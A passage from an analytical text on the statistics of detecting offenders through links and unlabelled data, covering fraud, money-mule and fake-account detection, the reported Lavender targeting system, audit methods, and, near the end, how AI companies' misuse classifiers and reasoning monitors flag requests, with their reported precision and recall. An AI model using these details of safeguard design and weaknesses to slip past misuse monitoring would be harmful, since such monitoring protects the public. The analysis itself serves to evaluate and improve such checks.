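Links can greatly improve detection. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, looked for bank accounts that criminals use to pass on stolen money. The table shows their results alongside those for Polonium and Bitcoin transactions.

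| Study | Target | Base rate in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chau and colleagues | Malware | Not reported | 87.1% recall at a 1% false positive rate |
| Cao and colleagues | Fake accounts | Confidential, but at least 1.6% | About 90% of the 200,000 most suspicious accounts were fake |
| Weber and colleagues | Illicit Bitcoin transactions | 9.8% of labelled transactions | 67% recall, 95.6% precision |
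| Ahmad and Deodhar | Money mules | 2.6% | 90.3% recall, 83.2% precision |

Polonium's precision depends on the missing base rate. If 1% of files were malware, 47% of its flags would be correct, but if 0.1% were malware, only 8% would be. Symantec could tolerate this because its other tools corrected most of Polonium's false alarms, and adding Polonium raised the company's detection rate by ten percentage points. The 87.1% recall covers only files that at least four computers had reported. For files on two or three computers, recall was 48%, which suggests that a few links are weak evidence.

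SybilRank spreads trust from people known to be innocent. Staff checked about 100 accounts, and those that passed became the starting points. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends:

new trust of v = sum over v's friends u of (trust of u / degree of u)

SybilRank spreads trust along friendships for a limited number of rounds, then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks accounts by the result. Fake accounts mostly befriend one another, so little trust reaches them. At Tuenti, only about 5% of the accounts that users reported as abusive were fake, and using SybilRank made reviewers about 18 times more productive than working from those reports. It did less well against fake accounts that had befriended many real users, and Cao and colleagues left out very new users because their few friendships made them look fake.

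SybilRank shows how much a provider can gain from confirming that even a few people are innocent. But it relies on offenders having few links to innocent people. This assumption is reasonable for mass-produced fake profiles, but much less so for a malware writer who shares a flat, an employer and a university network with innocent people.

In the Bitcoin study, a random forest that used only each transaction's own features had 80% precision and 61% recall. Adding summaries of neighbouring transactions raised these to 95.6% and 67%. A graph neural network did worse than the forest with these summaries, with 81% precision and 51% recall. These figures exclude the 77% of transactions that had no label. The labels came partly from rules of thumb about how criminals and legitimate businesses structure their payments, so the models may have scored well partly by relearning those rules.

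Ahmad and Deodhar's graph network caught 337 of 373 mules and raised 68 false alarms. LightGBM, the best of their models without links, caught 222 and raised 58, so the network found 115 more mules with ten more false alarms. The models without links did better at the top of the ranking, where LightGBM's first 100 alerts included 98 mules and the network's included 92. The comparison also depends on the settings, since letting the network sample more neighbours improved its ranking by almost as much as its lead over LightGBM.

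Those 68 false alarms may include real mules, because Ahmad and Deodhar counted every unconfirmed account as innocent, which they acknowledge is a limitation. The label "mule" also doesn't always imply guilt, since some people never learn what criminals used their accounts for.

The network's flag has a likelihood ratio of about 183, twice that of the provider's screen in the first section. At the provider's base rate of one in 10,000, the flag's precision would be 1.8%. Many banks could not build such a network anyway. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), another study of money mules, notes that a single institution often can't see the full graph of transactions, and that models that don't use such a graph still dominate the systems in use.

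### Hubs that link strangers

A *hub* is a node with a very large number of links, such as a university network or a large currency exchange. Two people who use the same hub may have nothing else in common.

Suppose 20,000 of the provider's accounts use the same address on a VPN (virtual private network), a service that sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses. Ten of them are among the 300 banned accounts. If the provider has caught 30% of the offenders using that address, the same share as elsewhere, about 23 remain uncaught. Each of the other 19,990 accounts is therefore linked to ten known offenders but has only a 0.12% chance of belonging to an offender. That is about 17 times the rate among unlisted accounts generally, so the link is evidence, but it is far too weak to justify a ban.

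Hubs also shorten the distance between nodes in the graph. Chau and colleagues found that 99.77% of Polonium's nodes formed a single connected group, because most Windows computers share system files and popular programs such as web browsers. Even without large hubs, suspicion can spread to many accounts in a few hops. If every account had 20 neighbours, the 300 banned accounts would reach up to 6,000 accounts in one hop, 120,000 in two and 2.4 million in three, almost a quarter of the provider's customers.

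### Bitcoin taint

Anyone can trace Bitcoin payments from one address to another, but coins from different sources mix in a shared wallet. Investigators call coins that come from a crime *tainted*, and they need a rule for assigning taint after coins mix. Suppose a thief deposits 10 stolen coins with an exchange whose wallet already holds 90 clean ones. The exchange then empties the wallet by paying one coin to each of 100 customers.

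The *poison* rule treats every payment from a wallet as fully tainted if the wallet holds any stolen coins. The *haircut* rule gives each payment the same proportion of taint as the wallet. *First in, first out* assumes that coins leave in the order they arrived, so the last ten customers receive the stolen ones.

| Rule | Customers affected | Taint on each one's coin | Total taint |
|---|---|---|---|
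| Poison | 100 | 100% | 100 coins |
| Haircut | 100 | 10% | 10 coins |
| First in, first out | 10 | 100% | 10 coins |

The thief stole 10 coins, but under the poison rule 100 are now tainted, and the total grows whenever they mix with clean ones. A thief could also send tiny amounts to innocent people and taint everything they paid out afterwards. The haircut rule keeps the total at 10 but affects just as many people, so the number flagged depends on the threshold. A 5% threshold would flag all 100 customers, and a 20% threshold would flag none. First in, first out affects only 10 customers, but which 10 depends on when they withdrew their money.

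The 100 customers may all have been unaware of the theft, and the rules differ only in how far they spread suspicion. The choice of rule can affect whether someone keeps access to financial services. Weber and colleagues say that false positives of over 90% are standard in the industry, presumably meaning that over 90% of alerts are wrong. They also note that anti-money-laundering controls already burden people with low incomes, immigrants and refugees the most.

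### Counting one link five times

Suppose the residents of a student hall share a single router. One resident opens five accounts and misuses them all, so the provider bans them. Another 200 residents have accounts, and each of those accounts now has five links to known offenders.

Suppose sharing a router with a banned account is 50 times as common among offenders as among other people. If one in 10,000 people is an offender, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and a single link raises them to 50 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.5%. If the provider treats the five links as independent, it multiplies the prior odds by 50 five times, or by 312.5 million. The odds become about 31,000 to 1, and each of the 200 residents appears to have a 99.997% probability of being an offender.

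The provider has learned only that these residents use the same router as an offender. Anyone, guilty or innocent, who shares the router with one of the five accounts shares it with all five. The other four links therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that a given resident is an offender stays at 0.5%. The provider should expect about one more offender among the 200 residents.

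In general, the provider can multiply by the second link's likelihood ratio only if that ratio was calculated among people who already have the first link. That ratio won't always be 1. If the five banned accounts belonged to five different residents, the residents might be part of a group, and each extra link would add some evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for each of the four extra links, the probability would be 2.5%.

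Polonium's edge potential is so weak that counting a link five times barely changes the odds, which limits errors from overcounting. For the same reason, a single good link provides almost no evidence.

### When scores become labels

If the provider bans people based on their scores and then adds them to its list of known offenders, its mistakes can spread through the graph. Suppose it bans anyone in the five-account example whose score passes 0.25. At first, only B's score does. The provider bans B, adds B to the list, and recalculates the scores.

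| Accounts banned | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.31** | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| A, B | 1 | **0.35** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | **0.29** | 0.14 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0.50** |

The scores in bold lead to the next ban. After four rounds the provider has banned everyone, including the accountant, without learning anything new about any of them. Someone who looked only at the final list would see a ring of five offenders, which would seem to confirm that guilt by association works.

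Chau and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while building Polonium. When they used files' scores to update computers' scores in the standard way, the computers' scores changed too much, which in turn changed the files' scores dramatically. They called this an "undesirable chain reaction". They instead used the files' scores only to adjust a separate reputation formula for each computer.

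### Limiting how far suspicion spreads

**Degree weighting** reduces the influence of hubs by dividing the score each node passes on among its neighbours, as SybilRank does with trust. A home router with four accounts would pass a quarter of its suspicion score to each, while the VPN address would pass 1/20,000 to each, or 5,000 times less. Cao and colleagues also removed the links of accounts with extremely many friends. But degree weighting lets offenders hide their links to one another by using a busy VPN.

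A developer can avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly by merging links that have a common cause. Ahmad and Deodhar give each shared address or postcode its own node instead of drawing an edge between every pair of accounts that share it. For the VPN, this would take 20,000 edges instead of about 200 million. They did this to keep the graph small, but it also makes the common cause visible, so the provider could limit the suspicion passed on through the student hall's router to one link's worth. This requires a record of the common cause. Flatmates who share a card, a phone and an address may appear to have three separate links unless someone groups them as one household.

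Hop limits seem to reduce recall only slightly in malware detection. Polonium's recall was 84.9% after one round and rose only to 87.1% after seven, and Chau and colleagues found that each extra round tended to add false positives. *CGraph* (2022), which scores web domains, found that looking only two hops away gave much the same scores as using the whole graph. A hop limit could miss more offenders in a search for money launderers, who pass money through long chains of accounts to distance themselves from the crime.

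The provider can stop the cascade of bans by letting only confirmed offenders raise the scores of accounts linked to them. In the five-account graph, the scores would then stay as they were after the first round, with B at 0.25, C at 0.17 and the other two at 0. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) takes a middle course and adds to its graph only computers and domains that are very likely to be compromised. But it scores further domains partly by their similarity to those it has already labelled, so a mistaken label can still spread.

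Clearing a person also lowers their neighbours' scores. If staff investigated C and fixed C's score at 0, B's would fall to 0.25, and D's and E's would fall to 0, because C was their only connection to A. A developer can also discount links that offenders forced on other people. *Integro*, a later system for finding fake accounts, predicts which real users are likely to be victims of fakes and gives less weight to those users' links. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Integro's precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's.

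### Lavender and the Unit 8200 presentation

In the earlier examples, a false alarm leads to a lost account or a blocked payment. Israeli intelligence officers say that a system that linked people to militant groups helped the military choose whom to kill in Gaza. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from anonymous interviews or inference.

The best-documented part predates the war. In February 2023, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". According to Human Rights Watch, the officer said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. The tool used PU learning, starting from people the military associated with militant groups. Human Rights Watch describes these people as suspects, so some of the tool's "positives" may never have been confirmed.

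A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine" that analyses people's social connections. Grounds for suspicion could include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Changes of phone or address would be weaker evidence in wartime, because many civilians also make them when they flee their homes.

The claims about Lavender come from six intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) drew on the same interviews. In it, four of the officers said that early in the war the system had listed as many as 37,000 men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military reportedly approved the system's widespread use after checking a random sample of its results and finding it 90% accurate. One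 officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target. According to Abraham, quoted in Longreads (2024), this was mainly to make sure the target was male.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. It told the Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and said its directives required analysts to check each target independently. That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, unless the military had stopped using the tool or regards its scores only as leads for analysts.

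Human Rights Watch infers that the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. This is plausible, but no published document confirms it. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, instead describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning. It cites reports that the system scored each person from 1 to 100 and used communication patterns, names and devices that militants had previously used. The Guardian notes that the officers' accounts don't detail the training data or explain how the algorithm reached its conclusions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

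Human Rights Watch also argues that PU learning relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when most of the data is unconfirmed. That criticism is too strong for the method's rankings, but fair if anyone treats a score as the probability that a person is a militant.

The reported accuracy figure could mean several things. The assumption behind the table is that only members of Hamas's military wing count as correct. The table uses prewar US and Israeli estimates, which put the wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people.

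| Meaning of "90%" | Implication | Non-members among the 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% of listed people were members | 3,700 |
| Recall | The list included 90% of all members | 10,000 to 14,500 |
| Accuracy over Gaza's whole population | Impossible with these numbers | – |

The third reading is impossible because members were so rare. Even if all 37,000 listed people were innocent and the list missed all 30,000 members, the system would have misclassified only 67,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people, which would still make it 97% accurate.

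The 90% figure is most naturally read as precision, since the unit reportedly sampled the system's own predictions. But 90% of 37,000 is 33,300, which is more people than Hamas's military wing had by either estimate. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad might account for the difference, or the estimates might have been too low. The military might also have counted people outside the armed wing as correct results. One officer said that the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar" for being a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition had brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Under a narrower definition, the same police officers would be false positives.

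The figure also depends on how the unit checked its sample. If the checkers relied on the same phone records and contacts as the system, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. For example, both could wrongly flag a relative or neighbour who was often in touch with a militant.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking that a target is male would catch very few mistakes if almost everyone wrongly listed was a man. The officers described what they did under pressure in the early weeks of the war, and the IDF described what its rules require, so both accounts could be true.

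## Measuring error when nobody is confirmed innocent

The Israeli military reportedly judged Lavender by checking a random sample of its output. A developer can learn something about a classifier before checking anyone, using only a list of known offenders and an unlabelled population. The developer can keep some known offenders out of training, then count how many of them the classifier flags and how many unlabelled people it flags.

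Suppose the AI provider raises its threshold, and the screen catches 30 of the 60 known offenders held out of training. Its measured recall is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%. This is recall on offenders like those the provider has already caught, so it gives little information about recall on the rest.

The flag rate, U, now means the share of *unlabelled* accounts that the screen flags. Some of these flags are false alarms, and others are offenders nobody had identified. A developer who treats every unlabelled person as innocent counts both as mistakes. The NSA's SKYNET analysts did this if any of their 100,000 random phones belonged to a courier.

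### Separating false alarms from discoveries

Let a be the share of unlabelled accounts that belong to offenders. As in the training formulas, U is the share of correct flags plus the share of false ones:

U = a × recall + (1 − a) × false positive rate

Rearranging gives the false positive rate, and dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision among unlabelled accounts:

false positive rate = (U − a × recall) / (1 − a)

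precision = a × recall / U

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives both formulas. The table applies them to ten million unlabelled accounts and a screen with 50% recall. An a of 0.01% means 1,000 uncaught offenders, a rounder number than the 700 in earlier examples.

| U | Flags | a | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
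| 0.2% | 20,000 | 0.01% | 0.195% | 2.5% |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 0.001% | 0.1995% | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.0095% | 5% |

The correction can halve the false positive rate when the screen flags only 1,000 accounts, but it hardly changes the rate when the screen flags 20,000, because at most 500 of those flags are discoveries. If a is ten times smaller, precision is ten times lower at either flag rate, yet the provider's data would look the same.

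The provider knows more about its false positive rate than about its precision. If the screen flags offenders at least as often as innocent people, the false positive rate can't be higher than U. The formula also limits a, because a false positive rate can't be negative. With U at 0.01% and recall at 50%, there can be at most 2,000 uncaught offenders. Jain and colleagues warn that estimates can fall outside the possible range, which suggests that an input or assumption is wrong.

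The provider can also compare the precision of two screens without knowing a, the share of offenders among the accounts screened. Precision is a multiplied by recall/U, where U is the share of accounts flagged. A screen with 40% recall that flags 0.1% of accounts therefore has 1.6 times the precision of one with 50% recall that flags 0.2%, whatever a is. Park and Walsh (2026) faced the same problem in *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* when predicting which hypothetical materials chemists could make. They assumed a was 8.1% and estimated a precision of 52% for their model and 47% for an older one. Their model stayed ahead across a wide range of values for a, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either percentage.

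### When the inputs are wrong

The correction works well if the developer knows a. Jain and colleagues tested it on twelve data sets by hiding labels they already had. In one set of bank records, where 9.5% of the unlabelled cases were positive, the uncorrected AUROC was off by 0.042 on average. Correcting it with the true value of a reduced the error to 0.007, but using an estimated value raised it to at least 0.088, which was worse than no correction. Estimated values still worked reasonably well across the twelve data sets overall.

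Estimates of a are less reliable when some offenders are more likely than others to be listed. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2024) gives the example of a disease whose severe cases doctors are more likely to diagnose than mild ones.

Unequal listing also distorts the recall estimate. The formula uses the screen's recall on *unlabelled* offenders, but the provider has measured it on listed ones. If the screen catches 50% of listed offenders but only 20% of unlabelled ones, its precision at a flag rate of 0.01% is 20% rather than 50%, even if the provider has the right value of a.

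The list may include innocent people. Jain and colleagues also correct for this. When a and U are tiny, their correction amounts to dividing the measured recall by the share of the list who are real offenders. If 10% of the provider's list is innocent, a measured recall of 50% becomes about 56%. But the correction assumes that the wrongly listed people resemble innocent people in general, whom the screen almost never flags. If they are affiliates and the screen flags half of them, the measured 50% was already correct.

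### Why accuracy, AUROC and balanced test sets mislead

At a base rate of one in 10,000, a screen that flags nobody is 99.99% accurate. Even measures designed for PU learning can favour such a screen. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing between models by *proxy accuracy*, which a developer can calculate without known negatives. It is the share of accounts the model doesn't flag, plus twice the product of the base rate and recall. A screen with 50% recall and a flag rate of 0.2% would score 99.81%, but one that flagged nobody would score 100%. Their other recommendation, a proxy AUROC that treats unlabelled cases as negative, avoids this problem and doesn't require the base rate.

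Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, measured the effect of counting every unlabelled case as negative. Across 14 biomedical data sets, this overstated accuracy and understated balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly. They recommend publishing both the raw and corrected figures, with the estimates used to make the correction.

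But even a correct figure can mislead when offenders are rare. Ramola and colleagues describe an artificial classifier whose scores follow one bell curve for positives and another for negatives. At the best cutoff, it catches 84% of positives and clears 84% of negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 84%. Its precision would also be 84% on a test set that was half positives. At a base rate of one in 10,000, its precision would be 0.05%, or one offender in about 1,900 flags.

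This classifier has an AUROC of 0.92, but if the provider raised the cutoff until half the flags were correct, the screen would catch only about one offender in 2,900. The AUROC can be high when so few offenders are caught because it summarises the whole ranking, while the provider acts only on the very top. Hidden offenders do not explain the gap, since they change the AUROC by less than 0.0001 when a is 0.01%.

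Some researchers still use balanced tests. For example, *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) evaluates its method on unlabelled pools that are half positive, using accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Flagging everyone in such a pool would earn an F1 score of 0.67. Such a test can compare methods fairly, but a developer who wants to know how many flags will be wrong has to calculate that from the recall and false positive rate, using a realistic base rate.

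### Auditing a sample of flags

The most direct way to estimate precision is to investigate a random sample of the flagged accounts. Suppose the provider's screen flags 20,000 accounts, and staff review 400 of them and find ten offenders. The estimated precision is 2.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 4.6%, so the flagged accounts probably include between 240 and 920 offenders. Halving the width of this interval would take about four times as many reviews.

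The sample has to come from all the flagged accounts. If staff review only the highest-scoring ones, the share of offenders they find will probably be larger than the share among all flagged accounts.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter when precision is this low. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent accounts they see, they will add about four false offenders to the ten real ones, and estimated precision will rise to 3.5%. To catch these mistakes, the provider can have a second reviewer check every confirmed case without knowing the first reviewer's decision. This would take little work because there are so few confirmed cases.

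The audit also helps with the unknown a. Turning the precision formula round gives

a = precision × U / recall

With 2.5% precision, a flag rate of 0.2% and 50% recall, the base rate a is 0.01%. The audit's interval gives a range of about 0.005% to 0.018%, before allowing for uncertainty in recall. This estimate is far better than any the provider could get from the methods for estimating the base rate in training. But it relies on held-out recall, so it may leave out many offenders of kinds the provider has never caught.

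### The rule of three

A developer may instead want to test the screen on people known to be innocent. If the false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among n randomly chosen innocent people is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × f is about 3. So if the screen flags none of the n people, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

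If a classifier raises no false alarms on 30,000 accounts confirmed innocent, its false positive rate is below 0.01%. A single false alarm would raise that limit to about 0.016%. Confirming that 30,000 accounts are innocent would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

Confirming that some accounts are innocent is probably a waste of time for measuring the false positive rate across the whole population. If the screen flags only 0.01% of unlabelled accounts, the provider already knows that the rate is no higher than that. Confirmed innocents are more useful for testing a screen on a particular group.

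The rule also requires a random sample of the people it describes. A provider could quickly assemble 30,000 well-known corporate customers, but a screen that flagged none of them might still flag thousands of students and freelance researchers.

### Searching for missed offenders

To estimate recall without relying on the list, the provider has to look for offenders among the accounts it didn't flag. If the screen has flagged 500 of 1,000 previously uncaught offenders, the other 500 are among the 9.98 million unflagged accounts. A random sample of 2,000 of those accounts would probably contain no offenders.

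In *stratified sampling*, the provider divides the unflagged accounts into groups and reviews a larger share of the accounts in the groups most likely to contain offenders. It might put the 50,000 accounts just below the threshold in one group and the rest in another.

| Unflagged accounts | Accounts | Reviewed | Offenders found | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 300 |
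| Everyone else | 9,930,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to about 30,000 |

Each offender found in the first group counts as 50, because staff reviewed one account in 50. The upper limit on offenders in the second group comes from the rule of three. If the screen caught 500 offenders and missed about 300 near the threshold, its recall is at most about 63%. But if the second group contains another 30,000, its recall is below 2%.

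An audit of this size can therefore show that recall is worse than the provider thought, but it can't show that it is good. To bring the second group's upper limit down to 500, staff would have to review about 60,000 of its accounts and find no offenders, which would take three people about a year. Finding one offender in the original sample of 1,000 would add 9,930 to the estimate.

### Auditing affiliates separately

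An audit of flags can't show how often the screen flags innocent affiliates, because it leaves out unflagged affiliates. Overall figures don't help much either. In the earlier example, the screen's overall false positive rate was only 0.15%, even though it flagged 20% of innocent affiliates.

The provider needs a sample of affiliates chosen without using the screen's scores. It could randomly pick customers who use the same hosting company as a known offender, or who belong to a professional association for security researchers. If staff confirm that 300 of them are innocent and the screen flagged 60 of those 300, the false positive rate for that group is 20%, with an interval of about 16% to 25%. If the screen flagged none, the rule of three puts the rate below 1%.

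At five minutes each, 300 reviews take 25 hours, although affiliates may need longer because their records look more suspicious. This is one of the best uses of a reviewer's time, since affiliates can account for most of the false alarms despite being such a small group. Each kind of affiliate needs its own sample, because the provider can't use a low rate for security researchers to infer the rate for people who share a flat with an offender.

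### Delayed outcomes in card fraud

Card companies are better placed than the AI provider, because they can phone a customer and ask about a purchase. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system in which, every day, investigators call the holder of each flagged card and record whether the purchase was genuine. The researchers used more than 75 million European online purchases, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The calls give the company a group of customers who were flagged as suspicious but confirmed innocent.

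The company learns about other purchases later, if at all. Some customers dispute a payment they don't recognise. If nobody complains within a set period, such as a month, the company treats the payment as genuine. Its "genuine" purchases therefore include any fraud the cardholder never noticed, so they are really unlabelled.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that AUROC is a poor measure for such a system because it doesn't account for how few cards investigators can check. They use *card precision*, the share of checked cards that are fraudulent. If investigators check 100 cards and 40 are fraudulent, card precision is 40%. If only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, the highest possible score was 50%, so they also divide card precision by that maximum, which gives 80% in this example. The company can't calculate this second figure until the late complaints arrive.

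The wait for a true label can be long. In the system studied in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the company blocked only 1% of fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait the "blind period" and says that confirming a suspected problem with a model can take six months or longer. Fraudsters can change their methods in the meantime.

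A random audit doesn't remove this problem if its results also arrive late. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old audits alone can't guarantee anything about today's error rate. Two versions of today's purchases could look identical even if every automatically approved payment is honest in one and fraudulent in the other. No method can tell them apart until some of today's labels arrive, so the company has to assume a limit on how quickly the error rate can change.

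Deng's method adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. Suppose audits that are three months old on average show an error rate below 1%, and the company assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.2 percentage points a month. The upper limit on the current error rate is then 1.6%. If the company has underestimated how fast fraud changes, the real rate could be higher.

Audits also compete with other work for investigators' time. Deng simulated random audits on three public data sets, assuming no change over time, and the method automated between 67% and 84% of decisions. Too few audits delayed safe automation, while very frequent audits eventually increased the total review workload. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators would ignore requests to check purchases that are probably genuine, because every such check leaves a riskier purchase unchecked. Random audits may therefore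 happen only if managers set aside time for them.

### Partial outcomes in money-laundering alerts

Banks find it much harder to learn whether a money-laundering alert was right, because they can't simply ask the customer. In the United States, software or staff flag unusual transactions, and the bank investigates some of them. If a transaction still looks suspicious, the bank files a *suspicious activity report* with the government.

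Few bank alerts lead to a report. In a 2020 report, GAO described a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Sixty led to an investigation and nine to a report, or about 0.1% of the alerts. The share seems to be higher at larger banks. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to further questions from law enforcement.

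None of these percentages measures the precision of a search for money launderers. A report shows only that the bank was suspicious, and some of the alerts that banks dismissed may have been real laundering. A report can also be useful even if the police never contact the bank about it, because investigators can search the government's database themselves. GAO found that agencies with direct access did so for about 133,000 cases in 2018. The industry group also has a reason to emphasise low yields, since its members pay for the system and want the rules changed.

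Government figures can make the same reports look far more useful. According to RegReport (2024), the Treasury's financial crimes unit said about 15.4% of active FBI investigations in fiscal year 2023 were directly linked to suspicious activity reports or to the routine reports banks file on large cash transactions. This is closer to recall than to precision because it is a share of investigations, not of reports, so banks could file millions of reports about innocent customers without lowering it.

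To estimate precision, somebody would have to follow a random sample of alerts to the end of any investigation. Banks can't do this alone, because they often don't hear what happened to their reports. In GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), industry representatives asked for more feedback on whether their reports had been useful. The Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured things such as how many reports led to investigations, but didn't consistently share the results. In 2024, GAO recommended that the Justice Department work with other agencies on a way to produce government-wide data on how investigations end.

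## How AI companies flag misuse and link accounts

AI companies can check each request as it arrives and block a single answer without acting against the person who asked. They also keep a history of each account and look for links between accounts. A wrongly blocked answer may waste a few minutes, but a wrongful ban can take away a tool someone needs for work, so an error rate that is tolerable for blocking answers may be far too high for banning accounts.

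### From a request to a ban

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, describes a typical system. Suppose a security researcher asks the model to find a flaw in a program and show how an attacker could exploit it. A fast *topical classifier* checks whether the conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower *reasoning monitor*, also a language model, compares the request and the response with OpenAI's list of risky activities.

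Much of this list is *dual use*, meaning it can help both attackers and defenders. Low-risk dual use includes teaching material that someone could misuse. High-risk dual use includes complex exploits and large-scale scanning for weaknesses. OpenAI forbids a further category, harmful actions, such as writing working malware or stealing credentials. It gave logged-in users high-risk dual-use help by default, but those who often asked for it had to verify their identity to keep access.

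For GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model released in September 2026, OpenAI also used classifiers that read the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), if the classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

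Flags are also added to the account's record. OpenAI gives accounts strikes and analyses flagged sessions in more depth, and human reviewers examine some high-risk cases. It considers how much harm the account could do and what the user seems to intend. It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for a verification programme, restrict some of the model's abilities, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person rather than everyone who uses the product.

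Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic usually sent it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it, and told the user. Anthropic also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company acts on reports from users as well as its own detection.

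### Where known offenders come in

Companies don't train most of these request classifiers only on known offenders. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a monitor trained on about 234,000 harmful passages and 807,000 harmless ones, all labelled by a language model. Anthropic trains its biology classifier on examples based on written rules about what to block and allow. A classifier trained on harmless examples as well as harmful ones can learn what a harmless question about malware looks like, which a model trained only on banned accounts can't.

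The problem is sharpest for whole accounts and networks of accounts, because an innocent customer's history is harder to label than a harmless question. Companies use information about known offenders at this level in several ways. OpenAI tries to stop banned users from returning under new identities, and lists failures to do so among its remaining risks. It also uses threat intelligence, meaning information about known attackers, to start investigations. Companies also use *behavioural fingerprints*, which are patterns of activity typical of a known group. An innocent account that matches one of these patterns can look like an offender's, just as the reporter's phone moved like a courier's.

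Tests can also include known offenders. OpenAI's test set for Astra's misuse monitor included conversations that its investigators specifically wanted the monitor to catch. As with any test on known offenders, a monitor that catches most of these may still miss other kinds of misuse.

### What can be learned from OpenAI's error figures

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set of examples, including attacks an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled every example.

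| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The monitor was therefore wrong about 63% of the prompts it flagged and 76% of the responses. These figures don't give a false positive rate, because that also depends on how many of the examples were harmful or high-risk, which OpenAI doesn't report. Rearranging the precision formula gives

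false positive rate = (positives / negatives) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For prompts, the part after the first bracket is 0.778 × 0.629 / 0.371, or about 1.32. For responses it is about 2.80. The table shows what the false positive rate would be for several possible test sets.

| Share of examples that were positive | False positive rate on prompts | False positive rate on responses |
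|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 15% | 31% |
| 20% | 33% | 70% |
| 30% | 57% | Impossible |

The last row is impossible for responses because the rate would exceed 100%. At most about 26% of the responses can have been positive, which still leaves a very wide range.

Even the right row would not give the error rate on ordinary traffic. A programmer fixing a website would rarely send anything like these examples, and the topical classifier should keep most of the programmer's requests from reaching the monitor. But penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, send borderline requests all day, so the hard test set may be a fairly good guide to the error rate on their requests.

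OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. Its false alarms do little harm to users, because the reasoning monitor checks them before blocking anything. Its misses matter more, because missing 10% of the dangerous prompts in the hard set would lower the share that the two steps catch together from 77.8% to about 70%.

### Accounts that OpenAI treats as higher risk

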